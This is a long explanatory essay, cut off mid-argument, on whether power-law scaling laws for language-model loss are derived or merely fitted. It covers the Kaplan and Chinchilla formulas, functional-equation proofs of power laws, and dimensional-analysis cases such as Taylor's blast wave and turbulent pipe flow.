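# Power laws in AI capability: derived from first principles or fitted to data?

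## What does it mean to say that capability follows a power law?

A power law is a relation between two quantities in which multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. It has the form y = a·x^c, where c is the exponent and a is the coefficient. In Kepler's third law, for example, the time a planet takes to circle the sun grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun. Many arguments about AI treat the performance of AI systems as a power of some resource, such as data, research effort or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model). Some of these arguments rest on a fit, which is a curve chosen because it passes close to measured points. A derivation would be stronger, because it would prove that the curve follows from premises that one can state and test without using the curve.

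The assumption is older than today's language models. A 2010 essay on an internet discussion forum argued that each doubling of resources brings roughly the same increase in capability, a relation it called the curve of capability. Its examples included chess programs, which gain roughly the same number of Elo points, the units in which chess players are rated, with each doubling of computing power. Go programs relied for years on hand-coded knowledge, and some gained nothing from a faster processor. They began to fit the pattern with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations. Another example was chip design, where each generation of computers takes about twice as much computing power to design as the last. The essay was meant to show that AI would not improve itself in a sudden runaway.

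One reader replied that "the same increase" has two meanings. The curve is a power law if each doubling adds the same percentage, and a logarithm if it adds the same number of units. The author chose the power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and named chip design as perhaps the clearest example. The chess example, as stated, fits a logarithm because each doubling adds a constant number of Elo points, though whether that gain can be converted into a percentage depends on what kind of scale a rating is. The same reader called the curve a rough empirical observation, comparable to the economists' "law" of diminishing returns.

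When another commenter pressed for a theoretical basis, the author conceded that there was no rigorous model and offered a sketch, which mainly assumed that the difficulty of finding solutions grows exponentially. Taken at face value, that assumption supports the logarithmic curve, which the author had not chosen. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, doubling the number of steps adds one to n.

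### Power law, logarithm and exponential

The table follows three simple curves as x doubles.

| x | Power law, y = x^0.5 | Logarithm, y = 1 + log₂ x | Exponential, y = 2^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 4 | 128 |
| 16 | 4 | 5 | 32,768 |

Each doubling of x multiplies the power law y = x^0.5 by 1.41 and adds 1 to the logarithm y = log₂ x. The exponential y = 2^x doubles whenever x grows by one, so each successive doubling of x has a larger effect. Of the three, only the power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law's exponent is the slope of that line, and its coefficient sets the line's height.

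The exponent can also be negative, as when y is an error that shrinks as resources grow. With an exponent of −0.05, each doubling of x reduces the error by about 3.4%. Over a small range of x, a power law this shallow is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic curve. As x grows from 1 to 10, x^−0.05 falls from 1 to 0.891, while 1 − 0.05 ln x falls from 1 to 0.885. If x grows from 1 to 100 million, the power law falls to about 0.40 and the logarithmic curve to about 0.08.

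### The fits of 2020 and 2022

The best-known modern power laws concern the loss of language models, not their capability. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%.

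Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on text from web pages. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), leaving aside those that encode vocabulary and position, and the datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The group fitted one power law for each resource:

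- for N parameters, L = (N_c/N)^0.076
- for D tokens of data, L = (D_c/D)^0.095
- for compute C, L = (C_c/C)^0.050

Each law applies when the other resources are not the bottleneck, and the compute law also requires the best model size for each budget. The fits cover six orders of magnitude in parameters, more than two in data and eight in compute. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is tokenized, and Kaplan and colleagues gave them no fundamental meaning. They expected a change of vocabulary to multiply the loss by a constant factor, which moves the line on the log-log plot up or down without changing its slope.

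With an exponent of 0.050, or one twentieth, compute has to grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, to halve the loss. Over the full eight orders of magnitude, the fitted loss falls by a factor of only about 2.5.

The million applies to the whole loss, because these formulas contain no floor. A floor must exist, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the group noted that its trends would have to level off for that reason. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put the floor into the formula for images, video and mathematics problems:

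L(x) = L_∞ + (x_0/x)^α

They named the constant L_∞ the irreducible loss and the remainder, which shrinks as a power of x, the reducible loss. They interpreted the irreducible loss as an estimate of the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model, and the reducible loss as a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly. They could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy for language, so their language formula has no constant, and its compute exponent is 0.048. *Effective Frontiers*, a 2026 theoretical paper, still defines reducible loss as the total loss minus the irreducible entropy of the data.

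A floor for language came with Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This group at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens in a limited number of steps. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call the equation the Chinchilla formula, after the model the group built to test its conclusions. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) disputes the fitted constants, but the equation remains a standard reference, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates it in the same form.

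Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats. The last two terms are the reducible loss, roughly an eighth of the total. Halving them requires increasing N by a factor of 7.7 and D by a factor of 11.9. Since training compute is roughly 6·N·D, this takes about 90 times the compute, which implies a compute exponent of about 0.15. The total loss would then fall from 1.94 to 1.81. No amount of compute could halve the total, because half of 1.94 is below the floor of 1.69.

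The two figures, a million and ninety, thus measure different things, and an exponent has a clear meaning only together with the formula it came from. Much of the gap between the exponents comes from the constant. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published compute exponents and finds that nearly all studies without an irreducible term get about 0.05. In one of its examples, adding an irreducible loss to a pure power law raises the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and gives a much closer fit. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) likewise traces part of the disagreement over loss and compute to the choice of fitting function.

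None of these formulas contains a term for capability, which is what a system can do. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Its loss on a large sample of web text was 0.667 bits per byte, about 3.5% lower than Gopher's 0.691. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in many subjects, its average accuracy was 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher's, but in college mathematics it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. A small drop in loss therefore accompanied a large gain in the average score, while scores on single subjects moved in both directions. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing as a power of compute. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability, and they left it to later work to check whether lower loss improves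 performance on useful tasks.

### Form, exponent and range

Kaplan and colleagues presented their scaling laws as fits to data. They wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of them, which made it difficult to say when the laws could be trusted. They hoped for a theory from which the laws could be derived, much as statistical mechanics explains the laws of thermodynamics.

A derivation from first principles might establish the form of the curve, the value of its exponent, or the range over which both hold, which are separate claims. A proof that loss falls as some power of compute would rule out a logarithmic curve, but it would not show whether halving the reducible loss takes ten times the compute or a million times. A proof that also fixed the exponent might still hold only for very large models, or only until the training data run out.

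The Chinchilla paper gives a theoretical argument for its power laws but does not prove that they hold for transformers. Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into three parts: the loss of the best possible predictor, the extra loss of the best transformer with N parameters, and the further extra loss of the transformer that training on D tokens actually produces. These parts add up to the total by construction, but that does not make any of them a power law. To argue for power laws, the group used results about simpler cases. Theory for two-layer networks suggests that the parameter term should shrink as 1/N^0.5. Results on the training method suggest that the data term can shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5, and the group assumed that this term depends on D alone.

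The exponents fitted to the data were 0.34 and 0.28, both below one half. With these values, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, compared with 16 times if both exponents were one half.

Researchers also have some choice in the form of the equation. Kaplan and colleagues had combined parameters and data in a different equation, which adds the two terms inside a bracket and raises the whole bracket to a power. They gave three principles for it, called the support for one of them significantly weaker, and said that the most important justification was that the equation fitted the data well. Later theory has tried to derive the exponent instead of fitting it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), for instance, starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token in a text falls as a power of the number of preceding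 tokens taken into account.

The 2010 essay acknowledged that the chess curve must eventually flatten, because solving chess completely takes a finite amount of computation. The language-model laws have limits too. When Kaplan and colleagues extended their formulas, they found that the compute law and the data law contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, where the loss would be about 1.7 nats. (A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day.) They concluded that the laws must break down by that point, give or take a factor of ten. Their compute law gives a loss of about 2.7 nats at one petaflop-day. Halving that loss would take a million petaflop-days, a hundred times the compute at which the two laws contradict each other, and they did not expect the compute law to hold that far.

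Hoffmann and colleagues found a bend within their measured range, where straight lines through the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs had different slopes, but they left this curvature out of their analysis. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicts held-out runs less well as the gap in compute between them and the fitted runs widens. A power law can also be limited to certain kinds of system, as well as to certain values of x. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies.

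## What can a functional equation prove?

The claim that each doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same percentage describes a property of a curve without naming the curve. Mathematicians write such a property as a functional equation, an equation whose unknown is a function, and then look for every function that satisfies it. For a power law the equation is

f(λx) = g(λ)·f(x) for all positive x and λ

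Here x is a resource, f(x) is the loss or another measure of performance, and λ is the factor by which the resource grows. Multiplying x by λ multiplies f by g(λ), which depends on λ but not on x, so doubling the resource has the same proportional effect on a small system as on a large one. A positive, continuous function with this property, called scale invariance, must be a power law.

### From scale invariance to a power law

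The proof takes five steps.

1. Setting x = 1 gives f(λ) = g(λ)·f(1). Hence g(λ) = f(λ)/f(1), and g is positive and continuous because f is.
2. Growth by μ followed by growth by λ is the same as growth by λμ. Working out f(λμx) both ways gives g(λμ)·f(x) = g(λ)·g(μ)·f(x). Dividing by f(x) leaves g(λμ) = g(λ)·g(μ), so g is multiplicative.
3. Logarithms turn products into sums. With h(u) = ln g(e^u), the last equation becomes h(u + v) = h(u) + h(v), which is Cauchy's equation.
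4. Write c for h(1). Adding up n ones gives h(n) = n·c, and because q copies of 1/q add up to 1, h(1/q) = c/q. It follows that h(u) = c·u for every fraction u. Every other number is a limit of fractions, and since h is continuous the formula holds there too.
5. Undoing the logarithm gives g(λ) = λ^c, and step 1 then gives f(x) = f(1)·x^c. The coefficient a is f(1).

For smooth curves, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* has a shorter proof. Differentiating the equation with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives x·f′(x) = c·f(x), where c = f′(1)/f(1). A 1% increase in x therefore always changes f by about c percent, and only power laws have this property.

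Step 4 relies on continuity. Without continuity or a similar condition, Cauchy's equation has solutions other than straight lines. For example, on the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, the rule h(a + b√2) = a + b satisfies the equation. This rule gives h(1) = 1, but h equals 169 at 577 − 408√2, which is about 0.0009. In 1905 Georg Hamel proved that solutions of this kind exist on all the real numbers, and their graphs come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. *Cauchy's functional equation and extensions* (Bingham and Ostaszewski, 2014) describes a sharp divide between solutions with "a hint of regularity", which are straight lines, and the rest, which are pathological. A solution must be a straight line if it is continuous at a single point or if it never rises. A loss that never rises as resources grow meets the second condition, so an argument about AI is unlikely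 to fail at this step.

The proof does not determine the exponent c, which can be any real number, including zero, in which case f is constant. Kaplan and colleagues measured a factor of 0.95 per doubling of parameters, which satisfies the equation, but so would a factor of 0.5. The exponent has to come from measurement or a further premise.

### How the premise selects the law

Small changes in the premise lead to different laws. The table assumes that f is continuous, and also positive wherever the premise only multiplies it.

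| Premise | In words | Resulting law |
|---|---|---|
| f(λx) = g(λ)·f(x) | multiplying x multiplies f | a·x^c |
| f(λx) = f(x) + h(λ) | multiplying x adds to f | a + b·ln x |
| f(x + s) = g(s)·f(x) | adding to x multiplies f | a·e^(kx) |
| f(λx) = g(λ)·f(x) + h(λ) | multiplying x multiplies f and adds to it | a + b·x^c, or a + b·ln x |
| f(λx) = g(λ)·f(x) for λ = 2, 4, 8, … only | doubling x multiplies f | x^c times a function periodic in ln x |
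| f(λx)/f(x) approaches a positive limit as x grows | multiplying a large x nearly multiplies f | x^c times a slowly varying factor |

The logarithm and the exponential follow from Cauchy's equation in much the same way as the power law. For the logarithm, multiplying x by λ adds h(λ) to the output. Multiplying by λ and then by μ therefore gives h(λμ) = h(λ) + h(μ), so h(λ) = b·ln λ. A chess program that gains a constant number of Elo points per doubling satisfies this premise but not the power law's. For the exponential, adding s to x multiplies the output by g(s), so g(s + t) = g(s)·g(t).

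The fourth premise combines multiplication and addition. Setting x = 1 and subtracting removes h and leaves f(λx) − f(λ) = g(λ)·(f(x) − f(1)). With K(u) = f(e^u) − f(1), and g now written as a function of v = ln λ, this becomes

K(u + v) = g(v)·K(u) + K(v)

Bingham and Ostaszewski solve this equation by swapping u and v. The left side does not change, so the two right sides must be equal, and rearranging them gives K(u)/(g(u) − 1) = K(v)/(g(v) − 1). The ratio is therefore a constant κ, and K = κ·(g − 1). Substituting this into the equation shows that g is exponential in v, and therefore a power of λ, and that f is a power law plus a constant. If g = 1 everywhere, the division fails, but the equation reduces to Cauchy's and f is a logarithm.

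The logarithm is also the limit of the other solutions, since (x^c − 1)/c approaches ln x as c approaches zero. This is why a power law with an exponent of −0.05 looks so much like a logarithm over a small range.

Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant, the irreducible loss. This form does not satisfy the first premise, because the proportional effect of a doubling depends on the starting point. In the Chinchilla formula with unlimited data, the loss is 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34. Doubling the model from about 10 million parameters, where the two terms are equal, cuts the total loss by about 10%, while doubling it from 70 billion cuts the loss by about 1%. Ten million parameters is thus a characteristic size, around which the curve's behaviour changes, and scale invariance rules out any such size. Only the second term, the reducible loss, is scale-invariant.

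Any other characteristic size also contradicts the simple premise, such as the amount of compute at which a benchmark score reaches its ceiling or a program solves chess completely. Broken power laws, in which the slope changes at one or more points, have a characteristic size at every bend.

### Doublings only, or only in the limit

Informal claims about AI often mention nothing but doublings. The curve

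f(x) = x^−0.05·(1 + 0.005·sin(2π·log₂ x))

loses the same 3.4% with each doubling, from any starting point, and it never rises. It is still not a power law. Its slope on a log-log plot swings between about −0.005 and −0.095 within each doubling. Training runs at x = 1, 2, 4 and 8 would lie exactly on a straight line and give no sign of the oscillation.

Physicists call this weaker property discrete scale invariance. Sornette (1998), in *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, illustrates it with the Cantor set, which is made by deleting the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The set looks the same when magnified by a factor of 3, with twice as many pieces visible, but not when magnified by a factor of 1.5. As the magnification x increases, the number of visible pieces doubles at each power of three and stays constant in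 between. The number therefore follows x^0.63 only on average, and its exact value is x^0.63 multiplied by a periodic function of ln x.

Sornette derives the oscillation by letting the exponent be a complex number. If multiplying x by one particular factor λ multiplies f by g, then x^c is a solution whenever λ^c = g. This holds for c = (ln g + 2πin)/ln λ with any integer n, because e^(2πin) = 1, and c is real only when n = 0. The imaginary part produces a wave in ln x with period ln λ. If the premise holds for every factor, including factors very close to 1, the imaginary part must be zero.

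In practice a second factor is enough. If the premise holds for tripling as well as doubling, it holds for every product of powers of 2 and 3, including negative powers. These products come arbitrarily close to every positive number, so by continuity the premise holds for all λ.

The premise may also hold only approximately, with an error that disappears as x grows. Jovan Karamata's theory of regular variation starts from this case. In *Homomorphisms from Functional Equations* (2019), regular variation means that f(λx)/f(x) tends to λ^γ for some exponent γ. The limit has this form because scaling x by λμ is still the same as scaling it by λ and then by μ, so the limit is multiplicative and the proof above applies. The function itself has the form x^γ·L(x), where L varies slowly, meaning that L(λx)/L(x) tends to 1 for every λ. The logarithm and all its powers vary slowly.

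A slowly varying factor can matter a great deal when the exponent is small. The function x^−0.05·(1 + ln x) has exponent −0.05 in Karamata's sense, but it rises from 1 at x = 1 to about 7.7 at x = 180 million before it begins to fall. That is a longer span than the eight orders of magnitude in compute that Kaplan and colleagues covered. A theorem about the limit therefore does not determine whether the curve rises or falls over a finite range, unless it comes with a bound on the slowly varying factor L. If there is an irreducible loss, the total loss tends to a positive constant, so its exponent in Karamata's sense is zero, whatever the exponent of the reducible part.

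### Is the argument circular?

Substituting a·x^c into the first equation shows that every power law satisfies it, with g(λ) = λ^c. For positive continuous functions, scale invariance is therefore equivalent to following a power law. If an argument assumes scale invariance because the measured points lie on a straight line in a log-log plot, the proof adds no support for the power law. A derivation needs a separate reason for the invariance.

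For some physical systems, the renormalization group gives a reason to expect scale invariance. This procedure averages over a system's fine detail, rescales what remains, and tracks how the model's parameters change as the scale of observation grows. A fixed point is a set of parameters that the procedure leaves unchanged, so a system at a fixed point looks the same at every scale. Physicists can thus derive scale invariance from the interactions between the system's parts. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* adds that some systems become scale-free only at special parameter values, as at a continuous phase transition, and that most power laws seen in experiments probably have other causes. A straight line on a log-log plot is therefore weak evidence that a system is near a fixed point.

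Even a fixed point does not guarantee a power law. *Normal form for renormalization groups* (Raju, Clement and colleagues, 2017) examines the equations for how the parameters change near a fixed point. If a change of variables can remove all the nonlinear terms, power laws follow. Removing a term requires dividing by the difference between one growth rate and a whole-number combination of the growth rates. When that difference is zero, the term stays, and logarithms or exponentials can appear. In the four-dimensional Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, the magnetization varies as t^(1/2)·(log t)^(1/3), a power law times a slowly varying factor, where t measures the distance from the critical temperature. Raju and colleagues write that such departures from pure power laws occur surprisingly often. The theory can predict something other than a power law, so power laws are not built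 into its premises.

Neural networks do not yet have an equivalent foundation. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) connects scaling laws to fixed points, but it also acknowledges that deep learning, unlike physics, has no precise notion of "scale" in data or models, and hence no agreed way to average over fine detail. Nobody has shown that the learning problem looks the same after the number of parameters is multiplied by ten.

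Another possible source of the invariance is language itself. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the loss of language models from word frequencies in several steps. One step uses Hilberg's hypothesis that the entropy of a block of text grows as a power of its length. The paper acknowledges that the question then becomes why entropy follows a power law in natural language. The argument is not circular, since the statistics of text can be measured without training a model, but it derives one power law from another. A third possible source is the freedom to choose units of measurement, which is the basis of a theorem by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

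### The requirements on Kaplan's joint formula

Functional equations are less decisive when the loss depends on two resources. Suppose that multiplying the parameters N by λ and the data D by λ^k always multiplies the loss by λ^−α. The loss must then equal N^−α·Φ(D/N^k), but Φ can be any function of one variable. The equation reduces an unknown surface to an unknown curve and does not determine the curve. Kaplan and colleagues filled the gap with the formula

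L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

which has this property with k = α_N/α_D, or about 0.74. A model eight times larger therefore needs roughly five times the data to avoid extra overfitting. They chose the formula by three requirements.

Their first requirement was that the formula allow a change of vocabulary or tokenization to rescale the loss by an overall factor. For example, if two tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, and two models give the whole text the same probability, their losses per token differ by the ratio of the token counts. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) also finds that a larger vocabulary raises the loss, because the model has more possibilities to choose from, and it corrects for this by comparing each model with one that ignores context. Kaplan's formula meets the requirement because its constants absorb the factor. A 10% increase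 in the loss multiplies N_c by about 3.5 and D_c by about 2.5. The Chinchilla formula also meets it, since E, A and B can all grow by 10%, so the requirement does not favor either formula.

The next requirement is that the formula reduce to the law for one resource when the other is unlimited. With unlimited parameters, the first term in the bracket vanishes and the loss becomes (D_c/D)^α_D, the law for data alone. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the outer exponent cancels the inner one, which leaves (N_c/N)^α_N, the law for parameters alone. Many other formulas have the same limits, including the sum of the two single-resource laws, because each term in the sum vanishes when its resource is unlimited.

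What singles out Kaplan's formula is the last requirement, that for large D the loss should have an expansion in whole-number powers of 1/D. For a fixed model size, write M for the first term in the bracket. The formula then expands to

M^α_D·(1 + α_D·D_c/(M·D) + …)

whose first correction shrinks as 1/D. In the plain sum, the correction shrinks as 1/D^α_D, with an exponent of only about 0.1. Kaplan and colleagues also considered a symmetric formula, [(N_c/N)^α_N + (D_c/D)^α_D]^β, which has one more parameter and in general no such expansion. Their reason for preferring 1/D was that overfitting should depend on the variance of a finite dataset, which falls as 1/D. They called this requirement speculative, because it assumes that no other source of variance dominates, such as small training batches or imperfect optimization. Without empirical confirmation, they wrote, they would not be very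 confident that it applied.

Kaplan and colleagues' data support the joint scaling better than they support the 1/D expansion. They measured overfitting as the percentage by which finite data raise the loss, and found that it depends only on N^0.74/D. But every formula of the type N^−α·Φ(D/N^k) has that property, including the plain sum and the symmetric formula, so the finding doesn't determine the shape of Φ.

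Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object to the third requirement. They write that the field has not adopted Kaplan's formula and that fractional powers of D can be expected in some situations when D is large. They fitted a constant plus a power of D separately at each model size. An expansion in 1/D would make the exponent equal to 1 for large enough D, but they found exponents between 0.48 and 0.55 for small transformers trained on web text, and mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for the published Chinchilla runs.

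Learning which token follows which is a simpler task, and the excess loss of a method that just counts token pairs does shrink as 1/D. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained a transformer on text generated from such pairs, its exponent was only about 0.55. A transformer can therefore have a fractional exponent even where a simple method achieves 1/D.

These exponents don't cleanly refute the 1/D expansion, which describes only the limit of large D. With Kaplan's fitted constants, the two terms in the bracket are equal at about 5 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, and the correction approaches 1/D only well above that. At smaller D, Kaplan's own formula would also look like a fractional power. The training methods also differed. Kaplan and colleagues stopped training when the test loss stopped improving, while Barkeshli and colleagues used each piece of text once in their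 own runs. The measurements do show that 1/D describes the data term poorly over the range they cover.

The three requirements leave four constants undetermined, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted all four to their training runs: α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The fit was excellent except on the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates. Their earlier fit of the data law alone gave an α_D of 0.095 and a D_c three times as large, 5.4 × 10^13. But with unlimited parameters and 22 billion tokens, the two sets of constants give losses only about 5% apart.

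## What can dimensional analysis prove, and does capability have a unit?

Dimensional analysis is a way to find what form a law can take if it must hold in every system of units. Switching from meters to feet multiplies every length by the same factor, and a physical law must still hold afterward because nothing in the world has changed. The freedom to choose units is therefore a reason for scale invariance that does not depend on a straight line on a log-log plot. In some physical problems it also fixes the exponent, which the functional equation does not determine.

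The general result is the Buckingham theorem, which the physicist Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. Suppose a law relates n quantities whose units are built from k independent base units, such as the meter, the kilogram and the second. The law is then equivalent to a relation among n − k dimensionless combinations of the quantities, whose values are the same in every system of units. If n − k is 1, the single combination must be constant because there are no others for it to depend on.

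### Taylor's blast wave

The standard example is the shock wave of a nuclear explosion. G. I. Taylor's *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion* (1950) contains calculations he had made for the British government in 1941, before anyone had built a nuclear bomb. He calculated the radius R of the shock wave at a time t after energy E is released at a single point in air of density ρ.

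These four quantities involve three base units. R is in meters, t in seconds, ρ in kilograms per cubic meter, and E in kilograms times square meters per square second. One can therefore choose the base units so that E, ρ and t all equal 1, and in those units R is some pure number S. Converting back to ordinary units multiplies S by the only combination of E, ρ and t that is a length. To find it, write the combination as E^a·ρ^b·t^c and match the units:

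- kilograms: a + b = 0
- meters: 2a − 3b = 1
- seconds: c − 2a = 0

The solution is a = 1/5, b = −1/5 and c = 2/5, so

R = S·(E·t²/ρ)^(1/5)

The radius grows as the 2/5 power of time, and the derivation uses no measurements of an explosion. When the United States declassified photographs of its first nuclear test, held in New Mexico in 1945, Taylor measured the fireball in them. Between 0.24 and 62 milliseconds after the explosion, the radius grew from 19.9 to 185 meters, which gives an average exponent of 0.401.

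Dimensional analysis does not determine S, because S can depend on dimensionless quantities such as γ, the ratio of the two specific heats of air. Taylor found S by solving the equations of gas motion numerically. For γ = 1.40, the value for air at room temperature, S is about 1.03, and the photographs then give an energy equivalent to 16,800 tons of TNT. But γ changes in very hot air, and the same photographs give 34,000 tons for γ = 1.20 and 9,500 tons for γ = 1.667. Taylor preferred the 16,800-ton figure because he thought the effects of heat and radiation on γ roughly cancelled. A later estimate put the energy at about 22,000 tons.

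The exponent is right only if the list of variables is right. If the source had released energy at a constant rate P instead of all at once, P would replace E, and matching units would give R proportional to (P·t³/ρ)^(1/5), so the radius would grow as the 3/5 power of time. The list also leaves out the bomb's mass, and this is justified only once the shock wave has swept up a much larger mass of air. In the earliest photograph, at 0.10 milliseconds, the radius was 11.1 meters, while the line through the later points gives 14.6.

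Taylor based his list on the assumption that the blast keeps the same shape as it grows, not on the units. He checked that this assumption was consistent with the equations of motion, the conservation of mass and the gas law. Parabola (2024), a mathematics magazine, contrasts Taylor's account with the simplified one, which derives the result mainly from units.

### Complete and incomplete similarity

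The pressure p of the surrounding air is another quantity that the list leaves out. Including it makes five quantities with three base units, so there are two dimensionless combinations, and the law becomes

R = (E·t²/ρ)^(1/5)·Φ(q), where q = p·t^(6/5)/(E^(2/5)·ρ^(3/5))

The theorem allows any function Φ. Taylor could ignore the outside pressure because q was small and Φ(q) tends to a constant as q goes to zero. Even in the last photograph he used, q was below 0.01. Taylor also found that his analysis stops being accurate when the pressure at the shock front falls to about 10 atmospheres, which for the New Mexico explosion happens at a radius of roughly 220 meters.

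The mathematician Grigory Barenblatt called this case complete similarity. As a dimensionless quantity becomes very small or very large, the unknown function tends to a finite, nonzero limit, and the quantity drops out of the law. In incomplete similarity, the function has no such limit but behaves like a power of the quantity, such as q^α, so the quantity matters however small it is. If Φ behaved like q^α in the blast wave, R would grow as t to the power 2/5 + 6α/5. Units alone could not determine α, which would have to come from the equations of motion or from measurement.

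Whether a system has complete or incomplete similarity can be hard to settle, as a long dispute about turbulent flow in pipes shows. The speed u of the fluid increases with the distance y from the wall. Engineers divide u by the friction velocity u*, a speed calculated from the friction at the wall, and replace y by the dimensionless distance η = u*·y/ν, where ν is the viscosity. Dimensional analysis then gives

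du/dy = (u*/y)·Φ(Re, η)

Here Re is the Reynolds number, which is the average speed times the pipe's diameter divided by the viscosity. In 1930 Theodore von Kármán assumed that viscosity has no influence away from the wall. Viscosity enters both Re and η, so Φ must then be a constant, 1/κ. Integrating 1/y gives a logarithm:

u/u* = (1/κ)·ln η + B

Barenblatt, Chorin and Prostokishin (2014), in *Turbulent flows at very large Reynolds numbers*, objected that von Kármán's assumption requires Φ to have a finite limit, which nobody had proved. They assumed incomplete similarity instead, with Φ proportional to a power of η. They also required the velocity gradient to stay finite as the viscosity goes to zero, which makes the exponent inversely proportional to ln Re. Three constants remained, and they fitted these to experiments that Johann Nikuradse had published in 1932:

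u/u* = (ln Re/√3 + 5/2)·η^(3/(2·ln Re))

The exponent in Barenblatt and colleagues' power law is about 0.145 at a Reynolds number of 31,000 and about 0.086 at 35 million. They stressed that the law does not follow from dimensional analysis alone.

Those two Reynolds numbers mark the range of the SuperPipe, an apparatus at Princeton University that uses highly compressed air. Zagarola, Perry and Smits (1997), in *Log laws or power laws*, analyzed 26 velocity profiles from it. They found a power law with a fixed exponent close to the wall and a logarithm farther out:

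- u/u* = 8.70·η^0.137 for η between 50 and 500
- u/u* = (1/0.436)·ln η + 6.13 from η = 500 to a tenth of the pipe's radius

Each formula fits its region to within about 0.8%, close to the measurement uncertainty of 0.57%. Barenblatt's law fitted poorly with its original constants. When Zagarola and colleagues refitted it to the SuperPipe data, a significant fraction of the points still deviated from it by 1% to 2.2%, in a regular pattern. Barenblatt and colleagues read the same data as confirming their law. They pointed out that fitting the logarithm to different experiments gives κ between 0.3 and 0.45, although κ is supposed to be universal. They also showed that their family of power-law curves has an envelope, a line touching each curve, that is nearly straight when plotted against ln η. Data near the envelope can therefore look logarithmic. *Self-similar Intermediate Structures in Turbulent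 Boundary Layers at Large Reynolds Numbers* attributes a systematic shift in the Princeton data to pipe-wall roughness.

The logarithm fits the SuperPipe measurements better at large distances, with constants that do not depend on Re. Later work points the same way, although *Direct numerical simulation of turbulent pipe flow* (2022) found no clear logarithmic region. The value of κ is still unsettled. *On the streamwise velocity variance in the near-wall region of turbulent flows* (2024) found the beginning of a logarithmic region at η of about 500, with κ near 0.38, while course notes from the University of Iowa (2025) give 0.42.

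The two Princeton formulas agree almost exactly at η = 500 and differ by less than 2% at η = 50. At η = 50,000, which is within the SuperPipe's range, the power law gives 38.3 and the logarithm 30.9. Someone with data only up to η = 500 could have had an excellent fit and still been wrong by almost a quarter when extrapolating to an η 100 times larger.

### Counting parameters and tokens

The inputs to a scaling law for language models are counts of parameters (N), tokens (D) and arithmetic operations (C). Each has a natural unit, so all three are already dimensionless, and k, the number of independent dimensions in Buckingham's theorem, is zero. Dimensional analysis therefore doesn't reduce the number of quantities in a law that relates the loss L to N and D. It allows any function L(N, D), whether or not it resembles a power law.

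Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop-days instead of operations, and some papers give the loss in bits instead of nats, which makes the number 1.44 times as large. Neither choice narrows the possible laws, because changing units changes only the constants in a power law or a logarithmic law. Seconds and joules measure training time and energy use, but the same sequence of operations produces the same loss on a fast computer as on a slow one.

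A change of tokenizer comes closest to a change of unit. Suppose that a new tokenizer makes the average token m times as long. The same text then has D/m tokens and, for equally good predictions, m times the loss per token. If the loss depended on D alone and the change of tokenizer were purely a change of unit, the law would have to satisfy

L(D/m) = m·L(D)

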